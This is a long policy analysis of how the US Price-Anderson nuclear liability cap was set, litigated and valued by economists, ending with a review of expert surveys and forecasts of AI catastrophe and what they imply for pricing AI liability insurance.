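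The final law set a fee of $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce. The AEC used a rough conversion of four thermal kilowatts to one electrical kilowatt, by which Dresden would produce about 800,000 thermal kilowatts and owe $24,000 a year for $500 million of protection.

The government's fee was very low by the insurers' standards. In February 1957 they had quoted Dresden a provisional premium of $250,000 a year for its private cover, and had set a minimum price for power reactors of $1,000 a year per million dollars of cover. At that minimum, another $500 million of cover would have cost $500,000 a year, about 21 times the government's fee.

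Whether the $24,000 fee was too low depends on the probability of an accident, which the AEC's staff couldn't estimate. If an accident used up the whole $500 million once in 100,000 reactor-years, which matches the most pessimistic answer about a major release in Brookhaven's poll, the expected cost was $5,000 per reactor per year and the government was overcharging. If it happened once in 500 reactor-years, the upper bound that the AEC's contractor calculated in 1965, the expected cost was $1 million per reactor per year. The fee rose with a reactor's power, which affects how much harm an accident could do, but nobody had calculated how often the government would have to pay.

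### The same cap with less government money

In 1965 Congress extended the Act to August 1977. Insurers were preparing to offer more than $60 million, and Congress reduced the government's share by the amount of the increase rather than adding the extra cover to the fund for victims. When the insurance pools raised their limit to $74 million in 1966, the government's share fell to $486 million and the total stayed at $560 million. The AEC had just told Congress, without giving figures, that the damage from an accident could be substantially greater than Brookhaven had estimated in 1957.

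In 1966, Congress amended the law to make it easier for victims to win compensation, but did not increase the money available. Many states at the time still required victims to prove that someone was at fault. Under the amendments, reactor owners gave up most of their legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning an accident that the AEC had found serious enough under its rules. Victims then had to prove only that they were injured, how much they had lost, and that the released radioactive material was the cause.

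### The vetoed bill of 1974

WASH-1400 had more effect on legislation than WASH-740, although it didn't change the cap either. In 1974, Congress was considering another extension while Rasmussen's team drafted the study. The bill kept the limit at $560 million. It also introduced deferred premiums of $2 million to $5 million per plant, according to *1974 Scorecard Vote* (1974), a record of senators' votes by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group.

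Some members of Congress did not want to extend the Act for long before seeing the study. Representative Teno Roncalio proposed extending it to 1979 instead of 1987, but the House rejected his amendment by 267 votes to 138 (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Liability*, 1974). The League supported the shorter extension, complaining that Congress was being asked to fix a low limit for more than ten years without knowing what Rasmussen had found.

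As a compromise, Section 12 of the bill that reached President Gerald Ford delayed the new law until thirty days after the Joint Committee sent Congress an evaluation of WASH-1400. In those thirty days, Congress could stop the law by passing a resolution against extending the Price-Anderson Act.

Ford vetoed the bill on 12 October 1974. He wrote in *Veto of Atomic Energy Act Amendments* (1974) that he would gladly have approved the other eleven sections, which mostly carried out the AEC's recommendations. He objected to Section 12 because it let Congress continue deciding on the bill after he had signed it. A White House memorandum in the Ford Library warned that doubts about whether Section 12 was constitutional could undermine the whole scheme and put investments in nuclear plants at risk. The AEC recognised the constitutional problem but feared that a veto would endanger any future extension.

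Ford's veto therefore involved WASH-1400, but he was not responding to its findings about reactor accidents. Under Section 12, a bad evaluation of the study could have led Congress to reject the extension, but the section provided no way to use Rasmussen's estimates to raise or lower the cap.

### Eighty reactors at $5 million each

Congress passed a new version at the end of 1975, two months after the final edition of WASH-1400. A White House summary in the Ford Library (1975) lists the law's main changes, including a ten-year extension, a gradual transfer of the indemnity from the government to private sources, and a higher limit on liability.

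The new law made the transfer through a retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor. Each new reactor added another $5 million to the private money and reduced the government's commitment by the same amount. The cap would stay at $560 million until the private money reached that level, and then begin to rise.

That happened in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor:

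$160 million + (80 × $5 million) = $560 million

The government's layer was gone, and each additional reactor raised the cap by $5 million. Shortly before the Act was due to expire in 1987, the NRC put the cap at $700 million, which implies 108 reactors.

Sandia's worst-case estimates became public in the same month that the government's layer ended. They included $314 billion in property damage from an accident at Indian Point 3. Under the 1975 formula, a reactor near New York City added the same $5 million to the fund as one in the countryside, and the total did not depend on any estimate of accident damage.

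### How much a utility could pay

Congress and the NRC did study one question about the size of the retrospective premium: whether the utilities could pay it. In 1976, Ronald Melicher, a professor at the University of Colorado, used four utilities' 1975 accounts to calculate for the NRC the effect of each paying $3 million or $5 million that year. He concluded that all four could have paid without undue financial stress.

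Congress wrote the $5 million maximum into law nine months before Melicher's study appeared, so the study tested the number but was not its source. Others thought the utilities could pay more. At a congressional hearing in March 1976, a Chase Manhattan Bank executive who dealt with utilities said he would be comfortable with $10 million per reactor.

Bailey and colleagues describe how NRC staff repeated the exercise with the same four companies:

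| Study | Payments that seemed manageable | Payments that caused concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $3 million and $5 million | None tested |
| 1979 | Up to $10 million | $20 million "might be marginal" |
| 1983 | Up to $10 million | Significant effects at $20 million, difficulties at $50 million |

These are payments per reactor in a single year. The studies provide a defensible limit on how quickly the industry can pay, because a fund is worth little if collecting it bankrupts the companies that owe the money. But a utility's accounts don't show how much victims would lose.

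### The increase of 1988

By the mid-1980s Congress had much better estimates of what victims might lose. In *Financial Consequences of a Nuclear Power Plant Accident* (1986), GAO, the congressional auditor, estimated that a catastrophic accident could cause up to $15 billion in damage to people and property outside the plant, and a less extreme "severe" accident up to $220 million. Property accounted for 76 to 90 percent of the potential cost. The results for each plant depended on its size, how many people lived nearby, and how they used the land.

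In June 1987 GAO compared the cost of a catastrophic accident at each of 119 plants with the liability limit, then about $700 million. At 115 of them, the cost could far exceed the limit. The most expensive accident would have cost more than twenty times the money available. A severe accident, by contrast, would have used up the $160 million of primary insurance but only a small part of the second layer.

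GAO's figures are much better evidence for a larger fund than for any specific limit. Congress could have left the old cap alone if it wanted to cover only severe accidents, but it would have needed $15 billion to cover every modelled catastrophe. *Authority should be extended on liability protection for a nuclear accident*, a note in the journal Energy, reports that GAO wanted Congress to keep the indemnity system but thought the protection too low for the worst accident. Reitze and Rowe (1987), in a law review article, suggested that utilities should create their own compensation fund if insurers would not offer enough cover.

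In 1988 Congress raised the retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, to be adjusted for inflation. With $200 million of primary insurance, the limit came to $7.34 billion, more than ten times the previous year's limit. Adjusted for inflation, it was about three times the original cap.

Bailey and colleagues found no explanation for the $63 million. Congress wanted a larger pool so that compensation would be fairer and more reliable, but it didn't say why it chose that sum or what total it wanted. The total is close to the $7 billion in WASH-740, probably by coincidence, because $7 billion in 1957 was worth about $29 billion in 1988.

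GAO's comparison may well have helped persuade Congress to raise the limit so much, because it was recent, came from Congress's own auditors, and showed that almost every plant could have an accident whose damage exceeded the limit. But Congress set the new limit at about half of GAO's highest estimate.

The limit on yearly payments matches NRC staff findings much more closely than the cap matches any accident study. Congress allowed the NRC to collect no more than $10 million of the $63 million in any one year. NRC staff had found in 1979 and 1983 that utilities could manage $10 million but might struggle with $20 million. Nothing in the record shows that Congress took the figure from those studies.

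### Renewals after 1988

By 1998 inflation had raised the maximum premium to $83.9 million per reactor. With 110 reactors in the scheme, the total cap was $9.43 billion. The NRC expected the cap to fall as old reactors closed. Bailey and colleagues calculated that in a pessimistic scenario, with only 51 reactors left in 2013, it would drop to $4.48 billion in 1998 dollars. Premiums would have had to more than double to keep the cap at its 1998 value.

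They gave Congress three options: raise the premiums to keep the total constant, let the total fall, or set it at "another (perhaps risk-related) value". In a footnote, they declined to speculate about what a risk-based level would be. They wrote this eight years after NUREG-1150, the NRC's second major risk assessment, and 23 years after WASH-1400.

They did update the affordability test, using accounts from 1996. Duke Power replaced one of Melicher's original companies, which no longer had a reactor, and Unicom had taken over Commonwealth Edison. For each company, they multiplied a possible payment by the number of reactors it owned, subtracted the result from its pre-tax profit, and worked out how much was left for shareholders after tax:

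| Utility | Reactors owned | Fall in earnings per share at $10 million per reactor | At $50 million | At $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duquesne Light | 0.75 | 3% | 16% | 32% |
| Duke Power | 5.13 | 5% | 23% | 45% |
| Northern States Power | 3 | 7% | 35% | 70% |
| Unicom | 11.5 | 11% | 55% | More than 100% |

The fractions reflect reactors with several owners. Unicom was by far the most exposed because it owned the most reactors. At $50 million per reactor, it would have owed $575 million in one year, about half its pre-tax profit.

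The answer also depended on which accounts the analyst used. Duquesne Light looked the safest by earnings, but after paying dividends it had only $1.6 million in cash left, less than the after-tax cost of a $5 million assessment on its share of reactors. It paid common shareholders $276 million in dividends that year, so it could presumably have covered the assessment by paying them less.

The sample of four companies was also small. Of Melicher's original four, only three still held reactor licences in 1998, when there were 47 licensed utilities. The test covered only one year, although a large accident would have required payments of $10 million a year for more than eight years. The NRC still concluded that most utilities could handle $20 million a year. It recommended that Congress double the annual maximum and leave the total premium per reactor unchanged.

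The Energy Policy Act of 2005 raised the annual maximum to $15 million and linked it to inflation, but it set the total premium at $95.8 million per reactor, the level the old formula had already reached through inflation in 2003. The same law extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2025. In March 2024 Congress extended it again, to the end of 2065, without changing the formula for the total premium. The current premium of about $158 million per reactor is therefore roughly the unexplained $63 million figure from 1988, adjusted for inflation.

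The table sets each decision beside an estimate of accident risk from the time, or, for 2024, the cost of an actual accident:

| Year | Cap | Evidence on risk | Reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $560 million | WASH-740: up to $7 billion in property damage | Halfway between zero and $1 billion, plus the $60 million that insurers offered |
| 1965 | $560 million | Unpublished Brookhaven update: $17 billion | Old total kept as private insurance replaced government money |
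| 1975 | $560 million, to rise later | WASH-1400: up to $14 billion, once in a billion reactor-years | Old total kept while the industry took over the government's share |
| 1982 | $560 million, with growth starting | Sandia: up to $314 billion at one plant | Eighty reactors at $5 million each, plus primary insurance |
| 1988 | $7.34 billion | GAO: up to $15 billion | A larger fund, with no reason given for $63 million per reactor |
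| 2005 | About $10.3 billion | NUREG-1150: core damage once in 2,900 to 250,000 reactor-years | Inflation since 1988 |
| 2024 | About $15.5 billion | Fukushima: more than $90 billion in actual damage | Inflation and more primary insurance |

Congress does not seem to have set the cap from damage estimates, since the share of the worst case it covered varied widely. The cap covered 8 percent in 1957, 3 percent in 1965, 4 percent in 1975, 0.2 percent in 1982 and 49 percent in 1988. These percentages are rough because the studies used different methods and assumptions. But the cap stayed the same between 1957 and 1982, while the highest published estimate of property damage rose from $7 billion to $314 billion.

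## How courts and economists used the accident probabilities

In 1973 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas asked a federal court to declare the $560 million cap unconstitutional. Judges had to decide whether Congress could lawfully choose a figure it had never derived from an estimate of accident risk. Economists later asked how much the cap was worth to the industry. Both groups relied on official accident probabilities, but the economists needed a number to calculate the cap's value, and the judges needed to know only whether a catastrophe was unlikely.

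### The residents' case

Duke Power, the regional electric utility, was building two reactors at McGuire, seventeen miles northwest of Charlotte, and two at Catawba, southwest of the city. About 1.5 million people lived within fifty miles of each plant. Forty residents, the Carolina Environmental Study Group and a labour union sued Duke and the AEC. They asked only for a ruling that the cap was invalid, not for money or an order to stop construction.

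Since no accident had happened, the residents had to show that the cap was harming them in some other way. They argued that Duke would not build the plants without it, so the cap was responsible for the warmer lakes and small routine releases of radiation that the plants would cause. Their best evidence was the industry's own testimony to Congress, over twenty years, that it needed protection. McMillan (1977), the trial judge in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, quoted this testimony at length. A Duke vice-president told him that the company would try to go ahead without the Act, but that several suppliers insisted on it. McMillan found a substantial likelihood that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the cap.

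The Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) called it "somewhat puzzling" that companies described the risk as infinitesimal but would not invest without a limit on liability. Suppliers' incentives help explain this. A firm that sells a few thousand dollars' worth of bolts for a reactor earns little and could lose its whole business in a lawsuit, so even a tiny chance of a lawsuit may outweigh the profit.

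### What the trial judge made of the odds

Most of the evidence at the four-day hearing in 1976 concerned how likely a major accident was and how much harm it would do. Duke and the NRC relied on WASH-1400 and suggested that the risk was small enough to ignore. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who testified for the residents, thought core melts were about ten times as likely as WASH-1400 had estimated. Reviewers at the Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that the risk was between one and several hundred times the study's estimate.

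Kendall also testified that, even if WASH-1400's estimates were correct, Duke's four reactors had a 2 percent chance of an accident with major consequences during their combined 160 years of service. That seems too high, because at WASH-1400's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of any melt in 160 reactor-years is 0.8 percent, and the report predicted that most melts would do little harm outside the plant.

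McMillan did not choose between the experts, writing, "The court is not a bookie." He found that the chance of damage above the cap was "not fanciful but real" using either side's odds. He did not need a more precise figure because he was asking whether victims could count on being paid if the accident happened.

He also found that a core melt could reasonably be expected to kill hundreds or thousands of people. This is consistent with the average core melt in WASH-1400, though not with the most likely one, which killed nobody. Kendall's summary of the study put the average at 400 later deaths from cancer and $400 million in property damage. If courts awarded $1 million for each death, which McMillan noted some awards had already exceeded, claims would total $800 million, well above the cap. But a few catastrophic accidents pull that average up, and families would have had trouble proving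 which cancers the accident had caused.

On 31 March 1977, McMillan ruled that the cap violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. He thought that the amount had no rational relation to the potential losses, that protecting plant owners from large claims encouraged carelessness, and that the residents received nothing of value in return for losing their claims above the cap.

Duke argued that victims did gain something, because plant owners had to give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident. McMillan replied that North Carolina courts already held people who used explosives liable without proof of fault, and would probably treat reactors the same way. He also did not expect quick payment, because once payments reached 15 percent of the cap, or $84 million, a court would have to approve a plan for sharing out the rest, and some money would have to be kept for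 illnesses that might not appear for decades. International law limited airlines' liability too, but he pointed out that passengers could choose not to fly, whereas a plant's neighbours had no such choice.

Congress had promised in 1975 to take whatever action it found necessary if damage exceeded the cap. McMillan hoped it would, but he did not think a future Congress's possible generosity gave victims the certainty that due process required.

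He also ruled that the cap denied people equal protection of the law, because the whole country would benefit from nuclear power while people near an accident bore the uncompensated losses. He suggested that Congress could instead have made all reactor owners share the cost or paid victims from the Treasury. In 1975 Congress had already required every owner to contribute if an accident exhausted the private insurance, but those contributions would replace government money under the same cap.

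The Environmental Law Reporter called McMillan's legal reasoning "fuzzy thinking". It said he had confused compensation for injuries with compensation for property that the government takes for public use. It argued that he would have done better to base the ruling on the unfairness of making a few people bear a burden that belonged to the whole nation.

### Why the Supreme Court reversed the ruling

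The U.S. Supreme Court reversed McMillan's decision on 26 June 1978 in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the nine justices. The other three agreed with the result but thought that the courts should not have decided whether the cap was constitutional. In a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that an interest in the temperature of a lake did not entitle anyone to challenge a limit on liability for an accident that had not yet happened.

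The residents had asked for a demanding legal test because lives were at stake, but Burger treated the Act as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts presume to be constitutional. The residents therefore had to prove that Congress had acted arbitrarily and irrationally, not just that the cap might leave victims unpaid.

Burger first reasoned that having any cap was rational, because Congress wanted private companies to build reactors and the companies had said they would not do so without one. The residents did not dispute this, but they objected to the figure of $560 million.

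According to Burger, Congress had used $560 million as a starting point and had never assumed it would cover every possible accident. He quoted Representative Chet Holifield, who had opposed the bill in 1957, as telling a 1974 hearing that "we set an arbitrary figure because it seemed to be practical at that time".

Burger then gave two reasons why a figure chosen in this way was acceptable. One was that experts considered an accident above the cap extremely unlikely. In a footnote he cited WASH-1400's estimates and the Environmental Protection Agency's criticism of them. He also quoted a 1975 Senate report that described accidents as much less likely and less harmful than people had thought. Burger called this conclusion a key factor in Congress's decision not to raise the cap that year.

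The senators probably had WASH-1400 in mind. If so, the study helped keep the cap at $560 million, but the senators had misread or simplified it. It had found that catastrophic accidents were less likely than the AEC had believed, but had not found the same for core melts in general.

Burger's other reason was that Congress had promised to act if the fund ran out. He thought the promise credible because Congress had helped disaster victims before, even when it had not promised to, as it did after the Texas City explosion and the collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) pointed out that Congress had not specified how much it would pay or how firmly it was committed. The Texas City victims had waited eight years for their relief act.

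Burger conceded that "whatever ceiling figure is selected will, of necessity, be arbitrary", because Congress had to choose it without knowing what accidents would cost. But he held that this sort of arbitrariness did not make the cap unlawful.

He answered McMillan's remaining points more briefly, saying that the cap did not weaken the licensing rules and that utilities had good reason to be careful because an accident would cause them heavy losses. He added that, in return for the limit, victims could collect from a guaranteed fund without proving fault, whereas a company sued under ordinary law might run out of money early on.

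### How much of the reasoning needs a low probability

Burger's claim that an accident above the cap was extremely unlikely depends on the accident probability. The property-damage curve in WASH-1400 puts the chance of exceeding $560 million at about one in 500,000 per reactor-year, or about one in 3,000 over the lives of Duke's four reactors. If the true chance were one in 500 per reactor-year, the chance over the same period would be 27 percent, which is too high to call remote. If nobody knew the probability, Burger could still have deferred to Congress's belief that it was low, as long as that belief was reasonable.

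Congress's promise would be harder to believe if accidents were common, even though it does not depend on an estimate of their probability. A government can plausibly compensate the victims of one disaster in a century, but if disasters happened every few years, legislators might decide they had already paid enough.

The argument about attracting private companies becomes stronger as accidents become more likely, because companies that expect large claims need more protection before they will invest. That is a weakness if the argument stands alone, because it would justify giving the most dangerous industries the most protection. The comparison with a bankrupt defendant depends on how much money the company has, not on how likely accidents are.

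Burger's acceptance of an arbitrary figure depends on engineers being unable to reliably estimate the cost and frequency of accidents. If they could, Congress would have less excuse for picking a number without using their estimates. But Congress could have defended a cap of $56 million or $5.6 billion in the same way, so some other reason is needed to rule out a cap that is far too low.

Burger relied on both the remote probability and the promise, and did not decide whether either would have been enough alone. He also limited his conclusion to the stage private nuclear power had reached at the time.

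Less than seven months after the decision, the NRC said it no longer considered WASH-1400's estimate of overall risk reliable. The residents could have used that statement to challenge the Senate's reasons for leaving the cap unchanged in 1975. The statement probably would not have changed the result, because Burger had already cited criticism of the study and written that "no one can ever know" whether $560 million would cover every accident.

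### What the cap is worth in dollars

Economists usually value the subsidy from a cap as the expected yearly damage above it, f × E[max(L − C, 0)]. A court can call an accident "extremely remote" without estimating its probability, but this calculation requires a value for f. If an accident above the cap is ten times as likely and all else is equal, the subsidy is ten times as large.

Suppose that the only accident above the cap costs $10 billion and happens 8 times in 10 million reactor-years. Under a $560 million cap, $9.44 billion of the damage goes uncompensated:

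- at 8 in 10 million: 0.0000008 × $9.44 billion ≈ $7,600 per reactor-year
- at 8 in 1 million: 0.000008 × $9.44 billion ≈ $76,000 per reactor-year

Accidents of other sizes can exceed the cap too, and there are no records from which to estimate how often they happen. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated these probabilities from two sources. They used insurers' premiums for the first $160 million of cover to estimate the smaller losses, and the NRC's probability of a worst-case accident for the largest. They assumed that losses between the two followed a log-logistic distribution, in which the probability falls slowly as losses become very large. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

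Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment with the same title as the original paper, showed that Dubin and Rothwell had misunderstood the insurance. A $160 million policy pays the first $160 million of damage from any accident, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that it paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million. Under that assumption, a $1 billion accident would cost the insurers nothing, so smaller accidents had to account for the entire premium, and the curve overstated their frequency.

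In a later paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), give corrected values of $13.3 million per reactor-year under the old cap and $2.3 million under the new one. They fitted the same kind of curve to two facts:

- expected claims on the $160 million policy, which they put at $280,000 per reactor-year
- the chance of an accident costing more than $10 billion, which the NRC put at 8 in 10 million per reactor-year

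The curve has two adjustable values, so two facts are enough to determine it. But solving the two resulting equations directly gives about $67,000 per reactor-year under the old cap and $36,000 under the new one, far less than the published figures. The way Heyes and Liston-Heyes fitted the curve may explain part of the difference. For each equation, they divided the curve's result by the target, then looked for a curve that made the product of the two ratios close to one. A curve that is ten times too high on one target and ten times too low on the other also meets that condition.

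The direct solution is very sensitive to the probability of a catastrophe. If accidents above $10 billion are ten times as likely and the premium stays the same, the refitted curve falls so slowly that the average loss is infinite. An analyst would then have to set a maximum possible loss, and the estimated subsidy would depend heavily on that maximum.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied their method to a reactor at Darlington in Ontario, where Canadian law capped liability at C$75 million. Experts disagreed about the probability and the cost of the worst accident there, so they tried several combinations. These are some of their estimates of the subsidy per reactor-year, in 1995 Canadian dollars:

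| Cost of the worst accident | Once in a million reactor-years | Once in 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | C$0.67 million | C$1.37 million |
| C$10 billion | C$14.74 million | C$16.33 million |
| C$100 billion | C$164.20 million | C$208.35 million |

For the C$10 billion accident, a tenfold increase in probability raises the subsidy by only 11 percent. A less than proportional increase is reasonable, because they refitted the curve to the same insurance premium each time, so making catastrophes more likely made small accidents less likely. But such a small increase is hard to believe, and they used the same doubtful fitting rule here. Even with these high estimates, they concluded that the subsidy was modest, at less than 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the C$10 billion accident, compared with 3.5 cents of environmental harm from a coal plant with scrubbers.

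The estimates for the old American cap differ enormously, even allowing for the fact that they use dollars of different years:

| Basis of the estimate | Value of the $560 million cap per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400's property-damage curve | $1,200 |
| A single $10 billion accident, at 8 in 10 million | $7,600 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes's two equations, solved directly | $67,000 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes's published figure | $13.3 million |
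| Dubin and Rothwell's published figure | $60 million |

For 100 reactors, the range is $120,000 to $6 billion a year. A critic and a defender of the cap could each cite an estimate based on official probabilities and reach opposite conclusions about whether the subsidy mattered.

All of these estimates assume that without the cap, the operator would pay for all the damage. Whipple and Okrent (1978) looked for technologies whose worst accidents could cost far more than the insurance and assets that a court could reach, so victims would go unpaid even without a legal limit. According to the Atomic Insights blog post *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, Rothwell himself later concluded that the Act had given the industry "no direct subsidy" and provided more compensation than ordinary liability would.

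A liability cap's value to a company depends on how much the company could pay without it, which can matter as much as the accident probability. Suppose that a utility has $2 billion in insurance and assets and causes a $10 billion accident. A $560 million cap saves it $1.44 billion, not the full $9.44 billion in damage above the cap. At an accident probability of 8 in 10 million per reactor-year, the cap is then worth about $1,150 per reactor-year to the company instead of $7,600. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $8 billion with or without the cap.

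## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe and the premiums they would imply

Judges and economists who argued about the nuclear cap could start from official accident probabilities, however doubtful. For frontier AI, most of the published probabilities come from surveys and forecasting tournaments, in which researchers ask informed people for estimates. The researchers mostly wanted to know how likely AI is to kill everyone, or a large share of humanity. To price a liability policy, an insurer needs a value of f, the accident frequency, for much smaller losses.

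### Surveys about extinction

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Its best-known survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

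One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. An insurer who based premiums on the mean would charge about three times as much as one who used the median. The wording also affected the answers, and another of the four versions produced a median of 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025).

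The question also had no end date, so converting the answer into a yearly premium requires assuming one. A 5 percent chance by 2040 implies a much higher yearly risk than a 5 percent chance by 2300.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* appeared in September 2026 and replaces the 2023 survey as the latest in the series. Its respondents answered in 2024, so their views were about two years old at publication.

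The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. Researchers put a similar question to the audience before a public event at Harvard, and the average answer was 50.5 percent. Many of these people presumably came because the subject already worried them.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to bring experts closer to agreement with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, counts 169 participants: 89 experts on various global dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They spent months exchanging arguments and competing for prizes.

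The organisers had hoped that discussion would produce a consensus, but the two groups still disagreed about most risks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6 percent, and the median superforecaster's as 1 percent. For a catastrophe, the estimates were 20 percent and 9 percent.

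Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the tournament estimated a roughly 3 percent chance of extinction from AI alone this century. This is presumably the experts' estimate, since the superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance of extinction from all causes combined. Individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, even after excluding the most extreme tenth of answers and seven people who answered zero.

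The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys in repeated rounds. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists and 60 economists, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of all people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

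| AI progress by 2030 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The assumption about progress changes the 2030 answer by a factor of more than twelve.

### Why extinction odds cannot set a premium

An insurer's price doesn't depend on how far an accident's damage exceeds the liability cap, and the insurer would pay nothing after extinction because nobody would be left to file a claim. An increase in the probability of extinction from 1 percent to 5 percent therefore doesn't justify a higher premium unless smaller accidents also become more likely.

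A forecast of extinction might help in estimating the risk of smaller accidents, since someone who thinks AI systems could escape human control will probably expect some costly failures along the way. But two people can agree on the probability of extinction and disagree by a factor of 100 on the probability of a $1 billion accident, and the premium depends on the second probability.

The odds of extinction matter more to the argument over whether to have a cap at all, because they greatly increase the expected harm above it. But no developer could pay for a disaster on that scale, with or without a cap, so the odds support regulation to prevent such accidents more than they support any particular liability limit.

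An insurer would need the yearly probabilities of losses of different sizes, from about $100 million to $100 billion, for which a developer would be legally liable. For a $10 billion policy, it would need these probabilities broken down by size for losses up to $10 billion, but only the total probability of larger losses. A legislature choosing between caps of $10 billion and $50 billion would need the larger losses broken down by size as well.

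### Forecasts of smaller disasters

The 2026 LEAP survey came closer to this range. The institute asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. They most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

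The two thresholds correspond to very different dollar losses. A transport accident that kills 50 people would count, though courts might award the families only a few hundred million dollars, while a cyberattack that costs $50 billion and kills nobody would not. The 62 percent therefore includes some losses near the bottom of the insurer's range and leaves out others near the top.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and could change their own. For each of 24 risks, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

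The average forecast probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments added no new precautions. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That figure fell to 12 percent when the forecasts assumed practical and cost-effective precautions, but no risk had a probability below 5 percent.

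Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these probabilities as if the risks were independent, because the risks are probably correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 85 percent. Estimates of reactor risk face the same problem when one fault can disable all the emergency pumps.

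The results of the Delphi study, which surveyed experts in repeated anonymous rounds, are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. Multiplying the LEAP experts' 62 percent by their one-in-four chance of an early date gives about a 16 percent chance, by 2031, of an event that kills at least 50 people. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of far worse harm from a single risk over a similar period. Their estimate is higher partly because they could count a global loss of privacy or the collapse of democracy as catastrophic, even if nobody died. They also rated only risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be unusually worried about the risks they study.

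The "severe" level on the Delphi scale covers financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion, which is almost exactly the range an insurer with a $10 billion policy would want. But the level also covers other kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. A privacy breach affecting more than a million people therefore counts as severe, even if it costs only a few million dollars.

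The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, although a $50 billion loss, for example, would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a cap. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing because some existing harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the severe level unchanged.

Play-money prediction markets, where people trade without risking real money, have used more suitable loss thresholds. In July 2025, traders on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a 34 percent chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 and 71 percent by the end of 2030, with each death counted as a $10 million loss. The cumulative probability rose by only 2 points during 2029 and then by 16 during 2030, which looks more like thin trading than a real belief about 2030.

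Another market, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, divided the damage from an AI disaster before 2027 into bands. It had hardly any trading, and the three highest bands all stood at 5 percent, so the numbers are very unreliable. Bands are still the right format, and they show how a cap changes the average loss. The market counted a thousand deaths as $1 billion, and the average loss was $142 billion. If payments are capped at $10 billion, and losses in each lower band are assumed to equal its midpoint, the average payment is about $1.4 billion.

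The easiest forecasts to check concern cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. An insurer can use annual loss figures like these, but the totals combine a vast number of separate crimes, and courts might not hold an AI developer liable for any of them.

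### The premium for a $10 billion policy

In the simplest calculation, every accident uses up the whole $10 billion. A yearly probability of 0.01 percent then gives a pure premium of $1 million, and 1 percent gives $100 million. These two probabilities are illustrations, but the published forecasts differ by even more.

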